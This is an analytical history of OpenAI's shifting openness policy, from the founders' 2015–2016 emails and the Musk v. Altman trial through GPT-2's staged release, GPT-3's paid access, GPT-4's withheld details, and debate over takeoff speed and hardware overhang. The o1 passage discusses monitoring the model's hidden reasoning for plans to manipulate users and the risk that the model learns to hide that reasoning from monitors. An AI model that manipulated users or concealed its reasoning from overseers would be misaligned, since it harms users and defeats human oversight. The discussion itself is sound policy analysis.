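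MIRI had no product to protect and expected its nondisclosure policy to hurt recruitment and fundraising, so it probably didn't adopt the policy for commercial reasons. Its willingness to accept those setbacks suggests that it took the policy seriously. But a group that expected takeoff to last thirty years could have accepted the same setbacks for the sake of faster research and fewer distractions.

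## Why did OpenAI promise openness and plan to withdraw it?

OpenAI's founders promised in December 2015 to share their work with everyone, but had already privately discussed what they might withhold. Their emails became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, and both sides released correspondence. The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this correspondence.

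### The founders' discussions before the launch

In May 2015 Altman, then at the startup incubator Y Combinator, told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In June he wrote that the project should use AI for "individual empowerment", since a distributed future seemed the safest. A foundation would own the technology, and a board of five would decide how to use it when it was not obvious what would be good for the world. He expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

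On 20 November Altman proposed a firmer rule. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to the requirement. Musk's reply dealt only with the corporate structure. The rule was much weaker than the nondisclosure by default that MIRI announced three years later, because researchers could still publish anything that wasn't dangerous. Altman did not say which danger he had in mind, and the rule would have covered both a sudden takeoff and a system that helped terrorists make a weapon. He wrote this four weeks before Alexander published his essay, so the founders had already considered that some results might be too dangerous to share.

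Their public message, by contrast, was meant to help with recruiting. Greg Brockman, who was recruiting the first staff, sent Musk a draft announcement two days later and said the most important thing was that it appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, which he thought was the best way to become a leading institution. On 8 December Musk told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

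OpenAI could not recruit these people with money alone. In his draft of the announcement, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with other offers. In February 2016 Brockman reported that new hires would get a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, while one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock. A promise to publish cost no money and appealed to scientists who build their reputations on published work.

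In its launch announcement, quoted in Fortune (2015), OpenAI said it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents. That wording allowed for exceptions, but Altman was less guarded when Steven Levy asked him whether OpenAI's systems could surpass human intelligence. In the interview, which Alexander quotes in *Should AI Be Open?*, Altman said he expected that they would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". Superhuman AI is an obvious example of a technology that might endanger humanity, and Altman was telling the public that OpenAI would release it within weeks of proposing that the board control such releases.

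### The emails of 2 January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Musk received a warning about openness from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The first published copies concealed Hassabis's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the thread from the 2026 court record with his name on it. The text matches the earlier copies.

Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counterarguments. He was also a competitor, and on the day OpenAI launched, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to everyone there. It is unclear, though, whether an open or a secretive OpenAI would have served Hassabis better. A secretive OpenAI would have attracted fewer recruits, but DeepMind could not have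 freely used OpenAI's results. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's published algorithms.

Musk forwarded the message within minutes to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research. Sutskever replied in less than an hour and made four points.

1. If a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with overwhelming hardware to build an unsafe AI, which will take off.
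2. As OpenAI gets closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open".
3. The "Open" in the name means that everyone should benefit from AI after it is built, and it is "totally OK to not share the science".
4. In the short and possibly the medium term, sharing everything is still "definitely the right strategy", for recruitment purposes.

Musk answered five minutes later: "Yup".

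Sutskever's first point summarizes Alexander's argument, which applies only if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is difficult to build. His plan to become less open has no such conditions. He did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was, so it is unclear from the email how he got from the argument to the plan.

He may have thought a hard takeoff was likely, or unlikely but so dangerous that OpenAI had to plan for it anyway. Someone with the second view would plan to become less open whether the chance was 5 percent or 50. That plan still depends on a belief about takeoff, but new evidence about its speed would rarely change it.

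The timing of Sutskever's plan also depends on how close a laboratory is to building AI, not on how fast it expects takeoff to be. Two equally close laboratories would start being less open at the same time, even if one expected takeoff to last ten days and the other ten years. He named no date or capability that would mark that time. The plan resembles Bostrom's scheme of starting open and closing later, and has the same weakness, which is that early openness doesn't assure anyone about the final stage.

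The remark about recruitment fits Alexander's argument that the careful developer can win if the best researchers join him, though it looks cynical. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI still lacked key ideas, that these came from top people, and that large computing clusters mattered less. If he was right, OpenAI was giving away its early ideas to attract people who would have better ones. That works only if OpenAI stops sharing before it finds the decisive ideas. The researchers it attracted may also have come because they expected the sharing to continue.

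### What OpenAI told the public from 2016 to 2018

In March 2016 a fact checker from *Wired* asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach for now, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits of its research. Eleven weeks earlier, Sutskever had written more firmly that it would make sense to be less open. Brockman also left out the hard takeoff and recruitment, which Sutskever had mentioned.

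The fact checker also asked whether OpenAI believed that putting the most sophisticated AI in as many hands as possible was humanity's best defense against a malicious AI. Brockman replied that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check, though he did not claim to have all the answers. As Alexander had objected, this defense fails in a hard takeoff. Someone who thought a gradual takeoff likely and a sudden one possible could hold both Brockman's view and Sutskever's without contradiction. But in the answers he drafted for *Wired*, Brockman gave only the reasoning that applies to a gradual takeoff.

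OpenAI later warned more clearly, and in public, that its openness had limits. On an undated "About" page on its website, it wrote that it would not "keep information private for private benefit", but that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. The page probably dates from 2017, since OpenAI put its staff at 60 there and Sutskever counted 55 people that July.

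In April 2018, two months after Musk left OpenAI's board, Altman sent him a draft of its charter, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine". In the charter, OpenAI says it publishes most of its AI research but expects safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expects sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important, a division much like Bostrom's.

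The draft contained no forecast of how long takeoff would last. The closest passage expressed OpenAI's worry that late-stage development might become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Like Sutskever's plan, this commitment depends on how near AGI is.

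### Computing power and the rivalry with Google

By 2017 Sutskever put much more weight on hardware. In a July memo that OpenAI (2024) released during the lawsuit, he inferred from history that researchers would find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware. He expected deep learning hardware to speed up tenfold each year for the next four to five years. He thought that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He expected finding that algorithm to take another two to four years of experiments.

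Sutskever's email comes closer to forecasting sudden change than any of the founders' other published emails. It concerns discontinuity, or how abruptly human-level AI might arrive, and doesn't estimate how long AI would then take to go far beyond human level. It also draws no conclusion about publishing. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Eighteen months earlier, the fear had been that someone unscrupulous would have an overwhelming amount of hardware.

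If computing power is the scarce resource, published ideas mainly help whoever has the most of it. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that algorithmic advances were "inert" without scale, and that a company like Google could copy any published advance and use it at scale almost immediately. If OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept working in the open, it might be helping Google "for free". This argument holds at any takeoff speed. Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right".

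Musk had also worried about China. In July 2017 he sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about its AI plans and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company and eventually a government project.

So when OpenAI forecast in 2018 that it would publish less for reasons of "safety and security", its founders had also heard a competitive reason and a geopolitical one. This doesn't prove that either shaped the charter. Karpathy no longer worked at OpenAI, and Brockman still considered openness an asset. In a reply to Musk the same night, Brockman wrote that OpenAI should keep other developers "honest and open via leading by example". He also remarked that OpenAI did not encourage paper writing, although at its launch it had strongly encouraged researchers to publish. (The launch promise could also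 be met with code and blog posts.)

### The emails in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's 2024 lawsuit alleged that OpenAI's close relationship with Microsoft had undermined its original mission of creating open-source technology free from corporate priorities (Metz, 2024). Within a week, OpenAI (2024) published a reply that used the "Yup" email to argue that Musk had understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The body of the reply quotes Sutskever's email from his plan to become less open through the words about not sharing the science. This omits the sentence about the danger of a hard takeoff, which prompted the plan, and the clause about sharing work in the meantime, partly to attract staff. Readers of the quotation alone therefore see a general policy that Musk accepted.

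The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported from the courtroom that Musk testified that "the 'open' in OpenAI represents open source", and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers scolded OpenAI for seeming to deny that meaning, since it might have said otherwise about its name in another case.

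The emails support Savitt's account of what the founders told one another. Musk agreed in June 2015 that they would keep discussing what to open-source, and he approved the later statements that they might share less. But he also joined Altman for the Levy interview, in which Altman promised that any of OpenAI's work would be available to everyone. People outside the company, who heard the promise without the reservations, had more reason than Musk to feel misled.

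Savitt also showed Musk the "Yup" email and asked whether xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, had made its advanced Grok models open source. "No, but it will," Musk answered, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Brockman testified that when Musk left in 2018 to build AGI at Tesla, Musk said he would have to do it in secret because shareholders would dislike it. Brockman was Musk's opponent and was recalling events from eight years earlier, but earlier emails make his account more plausible. In messages quoted by Lopatto and Field (2026), Shivon Zilis, an adviser close to Musk, recommended moving OpenAI into Tesla partly for the "stealth advantage".

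KTVU's courtroom notes may have garbled Brockman's testimony on OpenAI's own openness. In the notes, he answers "No" when a lawyer asks whether OpenAI open-sourced any of its technology while Musk was there. But OpenAI's "About" page, which listed Musk as a sponsor, said that it open-sourced software tools.

In those notes, only the testimony of Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, bears directly on takeoff. He described a February 2018 staff meeting where he challenged Musk's apparent wish to race toward AGI. He said staff did not know then whether it was science fiction to imagine starting a system one night and finding the next morning that it could take over the world. This suggests that some employees considered a takeoff within hours possible, though Achiam was speaking from memory and held a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million. He used the possibility to argue against racing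 but did not connect it with publishing.

OpenAI dropped the open-source mission from its certificate of incorporation in 2022. In closing arguments, OpenAI's side said Altman's reason was that the company did not want to accelerate its competitors' progress, according to KTVU. That reason is consistent with both fear of a careless rival in a fast takeoff and a desire to protect the company's market.

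The trial did not settle which it was. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. They therefore could not argue over whether Sutskever's reasoning was sound. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that the nine jurors, whose role was advisory, decided unanimously on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. The judge then dismissed the case. Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Musk said he would appeal.

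### Did a belief about takeoff lead to the plan?

Sutskever wrote down the founders' concern about a hard takeoff three years before OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2, and seven years before he publicly defended withholding the details of GPT-4. OpenAI therefore had the safety argument before it had products to protect. The concern also supported the charter's policy of publishing less about capabilities and more about safety.

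It is much harder to show that the policy changed because beliefs about takeoff did, since none of the founders estimates in the emails how long takeoff would last. Other beliefs changed between 2016 and 2018, and any of these changes would be a reason to publish less, even for people who expected a gradual takeoff. The founders came to think that AGI would require billions of dollars in computing power, and Musk told them they were losing to Google. In April 2018, Zilis reported that rapid improvement in OpenAI's bot for the video game *Dota 2* had made some staff worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

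The plan also required no sacrifice at first. MIRI expected secrecy to hurt its recruitment and fundraising from the start, whereas OpenAI would benefit from openness first and give up those benefits later. By then, it might have investors and products that made secrecy profitable.

OpenAI became more candid about the limits of its openness between the Levy interview and the charter, but outsiders learned about Sutskever's hard-takeoff reasoning and the recruitment motive only through the lawsuit. The researchers who joined to publish had the most to lose from not knowing these things. If OpenAI adopted Altman's rule of November 2015, their contracts referred to an exception for dangerous technology. They would not have learned from that clause that Sutskever expected OpenAI to share less as it got closer to its goal.

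## Did takeoff beliefs lead OpenAI to hold back GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4?

On 14 February 2019, ten months after forecasting in its charter that it would publish less, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld most of it. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue a short prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI explained in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that it withheld the model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and send spam and phishing messages. People could have done all this with GPT-2 as it was, so the danger didn't depend on how fast a later takeoff might be.

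### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI withheld GPT-2's training data, its training code and the weights of the full model, but published a technical paper and a much smaller model. In May 2019 it announced a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each before publishing the next. It also shared the larger versions privately with AI and security researchers. Synced (2019) reported the final stage on 5 November.

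| Stage (2019) | Parameters | Share of full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later revised them.)

The August release came with a report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University had tested how convincing GPT-2's news articles were, using samples that a person had picked out as the better ones, as a propagandist would. In one group of readers, 72 percent judged them credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. In November, OpenAI reported average credibility scores of 6.91 out of 10 for the full model and 6.72 for the half-size one, and took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI's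 partner at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their ideologies.

OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a usable system might need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. To see why, suppose a model wrote one in every hundred articles online, and a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of both the fake and the genuine articles. Out of a million articles, it would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also 49,500 genuine articles, so about five in six flags would be wrong. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would flag 9,990 fakes and only 990 genuine articles.

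OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but no working code or actual cases. The caution may have been unnecessary, the delay may have helped, or OpenAI may have been unable to see what spammers were doing, since it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Five years later, Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019, compared the decision to delay GPT-2's release to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

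OpenAI did not mention takeoff in the February post or in the main text of the August report. Its choices about what to publish and what to withhold also fit a fear of misuse much better than a fear of takeoff. Withholding the weights makes sense as protection against spammers, who need a working model. The careless but competent developer in Alexander's argument needs to know what works, and OpenAI published that information. It described GPT-2 in a paper and said it expected more computing power and data to improve performance further. It also conceded that nobody could control the underlying research without slowing down AI as a whole.

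### Practicing restraint before it was needed

OpenAI's second motive did concern future systems. Shevlane interviewed a senior OpenAI employee, identified by the pseudonym Cameron, for the Oxford doctoral thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. While OpenAI was developing GPT-2 in 2018, people told Cameron not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. That winter he had the model write fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was startled by how good it had become.

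Cameron said that OpenAI wanted to withhold the model because it might be misused, but also as "a symbolic thing". He thought progress was fast and would get faster, and that laboratories would not be ready in five years if they waited to change their publishing habits until doing so no longer looked like a joke. OpenAI also wanted to speak before Google, which Cameron expected to release similar systems in the usual way. In January 2019, Google researchers working on a related design had listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications.

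Clark gave a similar explanation in public. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), he said that if researchers succeeded in building AGI, they would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. This helps explain why OpenAI completed the last stage of the release. By November, withholding GPT-2 could prevent little, because several groups had replicated it and others had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a test case of the whole process.

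Practice of this kind makes sense at any takeoff speed. People who expect a sudden takeoff may practice on harmless systems because they see no chance to learn from dangerous but manageable ones, while people who expect a gradual takeoff may want good habits in place before each model becomes a little more dangerous than the last. Cameron's five-year horizon suggests the gradual view, and a remark by Miles Brundage, then on OpenAI's policy team, does too. In 80,000 Hours' podcast *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, recorded on the day of GPT-2's release, he criticized the idea that AI would not matter much until it suddenly mattered enormously, and saw growing evidence of "a more sort of gradual world".

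OpenAI later gave a different account of its motives. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, it wrote that it used to see AGI as arriving in a single discontinuous moment, and that the only way to prepare on that view was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had with GPT-2. Brundage, who had since left the company, disagreed. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him asking what part of the GPT-2 decision had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous, and answering, "None of it." He thought staged release had anticipated OpenAI's later practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from each.

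The evidence from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. His view that progress was gradual is on record from the day of the release, while OpenAI first attributed the decision to a discontinuous view six years later. But seven people signed the February post, including Sutskever, who had warned about a hard takeoff in his 2016 email. He or others may have had a sudden jump in mind without writing it down. The 2025 account was also convenient for a company that released products often, since it made caution seem to come from an outdated theory. Brundage suspected this too, and said OpenAI seemed to be setting up a burden of proof under which people with concerns would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

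Many researchers didn't believe either motive in 2019. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. Shevlane explains that the accusation came easily because a laboratory that calls its model dangerously capable is also claiming credit for a breakthrough. The February and November posts both ended with a note that OpenAI was hiring. The EFF, a digital rights group, worried that large companies would take the GPT-2 decision as permission to stop publishing, and asked OpenAI to at least give academics full access.

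OpenAI may have held back GPT-2 partly for publicity, but profit is a poor explanation. OpenAI created a for-profit company in March 2019, a month after announcing the model, but gave the model away that November.

### GPT-3 and paid access

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020 and offered access to it the following month as its first commercial product. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers through an application programming interface (API) and received the model's replies, but not its weights. OpenAI could monitor how they used GPT-3, vet developers who wanted to build products on it, and cut off anyone who broke its rules.

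OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the model. First, the revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the model was so large that few small businesses could have run it themselves. Third, OpenAI could not predict how people would use its models, and it considered an API "inherently safer" because the company could widen access over time and restrict it if a use proved harmful. OpenAI later repeated the financial and safety reasons in a comment to the US government about open weights.

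Cameron's account of the API's origins puts less emphasis on safety. The API began around January 2020 as an internal tool, because OpenAI learned more about its models when more of its staff could try them. People then noticed that it might be good enough to sell. Cameron thought that showing OpenAI could make money would help its relationship with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019. This account doesn't rule out the misuse argument. Shevlane observes that a company needs to control access to a model whether it wants to prevent misuse or to charge for the model. We therefore can't tell from the API alone which aim mattered more.

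Concern about AGI did affect the paper. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI had delayed it, which was "one of the things we could do for AGI stuff", though he said a delay of months hardly counted. He found the wait nerve-racking because another laboratory might have published first. OpenAI also tried to make the paper dull by filling it with graphs and analysis and not featuring samples of the model's writing prominently, and it published no blog post to introduce the paper.

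Cameron did not say whether he was worried about a fast takeoff, a race between labs or something else. But his account comes closer than any other evidence about these releases to showing that OpenAI accepted a risk to itself because of where AI might lead. The effect was small, since GPT-3 became one of the most talked-about AI systems yet when customers began posting examples of what it could do in July.

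Connor Leahy, a researcher who later co-founded Conjecture, told Shevlane that before GPT-3 most people had thought it silly to pursue better AI by making models larger. He believed this skepticism had usefully slowed progress, and that OpenAI had ended it by showing how well the approach worked. He called the publication potentially "one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever." He thought OpenAI had restricted the wrong thing, since the API kept GPT-3 away from spammers but every well-funded laboratory could learn from the paper what to build next.

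In September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, and Microsoft (2020) called the license exclusive. InfoQ (2020) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms, and that OpenAI said the deal would not affect API users. According to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3*, customers could still use the API, but only Microsoft could see and adapt the underlying code. Musk wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

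Critics saw a contradiction between calling a model too dangerous to release and licensing it to one of the world's richest companies. Tech Policy Press makes this argument, but calls the license a $1 billion deal, apparently confusing it with Microsoft's investment the year before. If the danger was spam, the license was consistent with OpenAI's caution, since Microsoft was unlikely to flood the internet with fake news. It is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's fear that an unscrupulous developer with overwhelming hardware could start a hard takeoff. OpenAI presumably did not consider Microsoft unscrupulous, but it was still giving its most advanced model to a company with enormous computing power and its own commercial goals.

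### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

By the time it announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, OpenAI had stopped publishing its methods as well. Its technical report of about a hundred pages gave no details of the model's size or architecture, the hardware and computing power used in training, how OpenAI assembled the training data, or the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. It planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing those considerations against the scientific value of openness.

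In an interview with James Vincent of The Verge published the next day, Sutskever said competition was, for the time being, the more important of the two reasons for the decision. He said nearly the whole company had worked on GPT-4 for a long time, and many other companies wanted to build the same thing. He expected safety to become more important as models grew powerful enough for someone to cause great harm with them easily. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever said the company had simply been wrong. He argued that anyone who believed AGI would one day be immensely powerful should see that open-sourcing it was a bad idea, and he thought this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

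This argument, unlike the one in his 2016 email, does not depend on a hard takeoff. He spoke of how powerful AI would become and how easily people could do harm with it, which are reasons for secrecy at any takeoff speed. His admission of error is puzzling, because he had planned all along for the early sharing to end. Either he had since concluded that even the early sharing was a mistake, or he was rejecting the 2015 public promise.

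OpenAI discussed the pace of AI development in the GPT-4 system card, a document on the model's risks published with the report. It was concerned that releasing GPT-4 could intensify the race between developers, lower safety standards and bring advanced AI sooner. It had asked expert forecasters how to reduce this risk, and their suggestions included delaying the release by a further six months and publicizing the model more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI did not estimate how long a takeoff would last, but its concern about racing and timelines is still a reason to withhold a training method, since rivals who learn it can catch up faster.

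Unlike the GPT-2 decision, the omissions from the GPT-4 report are what one would expect from a developer worried about takeoff, but equally from a company protecting its product. Some suspected that OpenAI also wanted to withhold details of the training data that might have helped copyright holders sue. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic objected that people outside OpenAI needed to know about the data to judge where the model would fail. OpenAI could have answered him by describing the data in general terms, without revealing how to build the model.

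### The hidden reasoning of o1

OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to work through a problem in writing before answering. It hid this "chain of thought" from users and showed them a summary written by a model. OpenAI hoped to read the raw text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to manipulate the user. It argued that this required the model to be free to write whatever it was thinking, so the company could not train the text to be polite or to follow its content rules. OpenAI did not want to show users text without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the text.

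Competition explains the secrecy more directly than monitoring does, because a rival can train its own model to imitate o1's written reasoning. The monitoring argument has some force, because public access would put OpenAI under pressure to train away embarrassing passages, and o1 might then learn to hide the reasoning that monitors most need to see. But that is a reason not to train o1 to make its reasoning look good, and OpenAI could have avoided such training while letting outside safety researchers read the text. OpenAI did not say that hiding the text would slow a takeoff.

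### Separating misuse, competition and takeoff

Sutskever's email predates all four releases, so a belief about takeoff could have influenced any of them. But if that belief had driven OpenAI's policy, we would expect OpenAI to have protected its methods first. Instead, it published the methods for GPT-2 and GPT-3 and restricted the finished models. It also released GPT-2 in full after finding no strong evidence of misuse, though that finding would have done little to reassure a developer who feared what GPT-2's successors might become.

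OpenAI's own account of its changing beliefs further weakens the takeoff explanation. OpenAI says it once expected a discontinuous leap but came to expect a series of gradually more useful systems. It gives no date for the change, but says the newer view led it to release systems early so that society could adapt. Over the same years, it went from publishing GPT-2's weights to concealing GPT-4's size and o1's reasoning. A more gradual forecast may help explain why OpenAI let millions of people use its systems, but not why it told them less about how the systems worked. OpenAI had already said it no longer expected a sudden takeoff when it released open-weight models again in 2025, so a recent change in that belief did not prompt the release.

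OpenAI's incentives for secrecy also changed. Withholding GPT-2 brought ridicule from other researchers and no revenue, and delaying the GPT-3 paper risked losing credit to a rival. Once OpenAI sold access to its models, secrecy helped it earn money. By early 2020, the journalist Karen Hao already described the company as "obsessed with maintaining secrecy" and attributed this partly to its need for revenue, according to a summary of her article in The Next Web (2020).

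OpenAI named its commercial motives itself, so the accusation that it used safety to disguise them is only partly fair. It cited funding for GPT-3, competition for GPT-4 and competitive advantage for o1, and Sutskever ranked competition above safety as a reason. OpenAI argues that revenue pays for safety research and that an API lets it stop misuse. This defense holds for offering a model through an API, but it does not justify concealing the model's size. A company with no opinion about takeoff could have made all of these decisions from GPT-3 onward.

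## Does a gradual takeoff justify releasing systems early?

In February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman explicitly cited takeoff speed as a reason for releasing systems early in his essay for OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He also revised the company's founding promise. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum discussion of the essay, quotes him as writing that OpenAI had been "wrong in our original thinking about openness". The company now wanted to work out how to share access to its systems safely.

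Altman wrote that AGI might come soon or far in the future, and that the takeoff after it might be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was short timelines with a slow takeoff.

1. A slow takeoff gives developers more time to solve safety problems by experiment and gives society more time to adapt.
2. If AGI comes soon, less of a compute overhang will have built up, so takeoff is likely to be slower.
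3. Developers will probably also find it easier to coordinate if AGI comes soon.
4. Releasing successively more powerful systems lets people experience their benefits and harms, and lets governments regulate them, while the stakes are still low.
5. Developers who learn from weaker systems are less likely to face a situation where they have only one chance to get things right.

OpenAI calls this practice of releasing successive systems early, so that society and developers learn from each, iterative deployment.

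Altman did not explain why coordination would be easier. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two people outside OpenAI tried to supply such missing reasons. They pointed out that in 2023 there were only a handful of leading laboratories, all of them Western, and most took the risks of AI seriously. They added that training needed so much hardware that everyone could see who was doing it.

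The essay argues that if AI improves gradually, early release helps people prepare for what comes next. It also claims that building AI early makes its improvement gradual. A laboratory could act on this second claim without releasing anything, because a large model uses up idle hardware whether or not the public can try it. Release mainly affects how gradual the progress looks to outsiders. If a laboratory trains ten models, each a little better than the last, and publishes only the tenth, outsiders see a jump even though its staff saw gradual progress.

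Altman wrote that even if takeoff started slowly, OpenAI expected it "to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". Early release would therefore give society practice with the earlier systems, and those lessons would have to carry over to much stronger ones that arrived in quick succession. He said OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms, such as accelerating an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits, but he didn't say how OpenAI would know when that had happened.

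OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for more than two years by then. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* had defended deployment on the grounds that it taught the company about misuse, which often took different forms from those the company had feared most. One commenter in the forum discussion suspected that the takeoff argument was a rationalization of what Altman wanted to do anyway. The order of events is consistent with that suspicion, but Brundage's remark about a gradual world shows that at least one person at OpenAI held such a view in 2019.

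### A numerical example of overhang

Suppose the world's largest computing cluster has 1 unit of computing power today and doubles in power every year. Suppose also that training a human-level AI takes 64 units and training one far beyond human level takes 1,024. Developers who use all the hardware as it arrives reach human level in year 6 and go far beyond it in year 10, so takeoff lasts four years.

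If they instead stop all large training runs until year 10, 1,024 units will be available when they resume. They can then go from below human level to far beyond it as fast as they can train the models. Stopping delays human-level AI by four years but doesn't delay the far more dangerous system. This is the basis of the case against pausing training without restricting chip production.

| Growth in hardware | Large training runs | Human level | Far beyond it | Takeoff |
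|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles yearly | From the start | Year 6 | Year 10 | 4 years |
| Doubles yearly | From year 10 | Year 10 | Year 10 | Under a year |
| Doubles every two years until year 10, then yearly | From year 10 | Year 11 | Year 15 | 4 years |
| Doubles every six months | From the start | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |

The argument works only if hardware keeps improving while nobody trains large models. If a pause reduces demand for chips, hardware may improve more slowly. In the third row, it doubles every two years during the pause, so no overhang builds up, and takeoff comes five years later but is no shorter. A commenter on the reconstruction thought governments would find it easier to slow chip factories than software, because the factories depend on a fragile international supply chain.

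Unused ideas can also form an overhang. Alexander described this version of the argument in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten criticizing OpenAI's essay, before rejecting the case for speed. On this argument, if researchers find the easy improvements to algorithms now, later progress will depend on buying more hardware, which is slow and conspicuous. Otherwise, a somewhat superhuman AI might find those improvements and become vastly superhuman before anyone noticed.

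It is also unclear whether waiting makes the overhang larger. Another commenter objected that if AGI arrives very soon, developers will have the most room to suddenly increase their spending on computing power. Altman's later remarks strengthen this objection. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"*, he thought existing hardware was good enough for AGI. If so, a developer who found the right method could scale it up quickly. One commenter replied that Altman meant something else by overhang. This commenter was unsure whether short timelines are best, but thought that after a ten-year delay in AGI research, hardware might be good enough to run AGI on a small cluster or even a laptop, which would make it easier for small projects to create dangerous superintelligence.

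### The cost in time

Building AI early shortens the time left before takeoff, which Alexander called "burning timeline." In 2022, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, so safety researchers seemed to have eight years left instead of twenty. Alexander thought the forecasters had overreacted, and he did not estimate how much of the change was due to OpenAI.

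Defenders of early release argue that a year during takeoff is more useful than a year before it. Researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and can use each model to help make the next one safe. Governments usually respond to things they can already see. Alexander adds that a frightening accident might persuade countries and companies to cooperate, which would help much more five years before the most dangerous systems than five months before.

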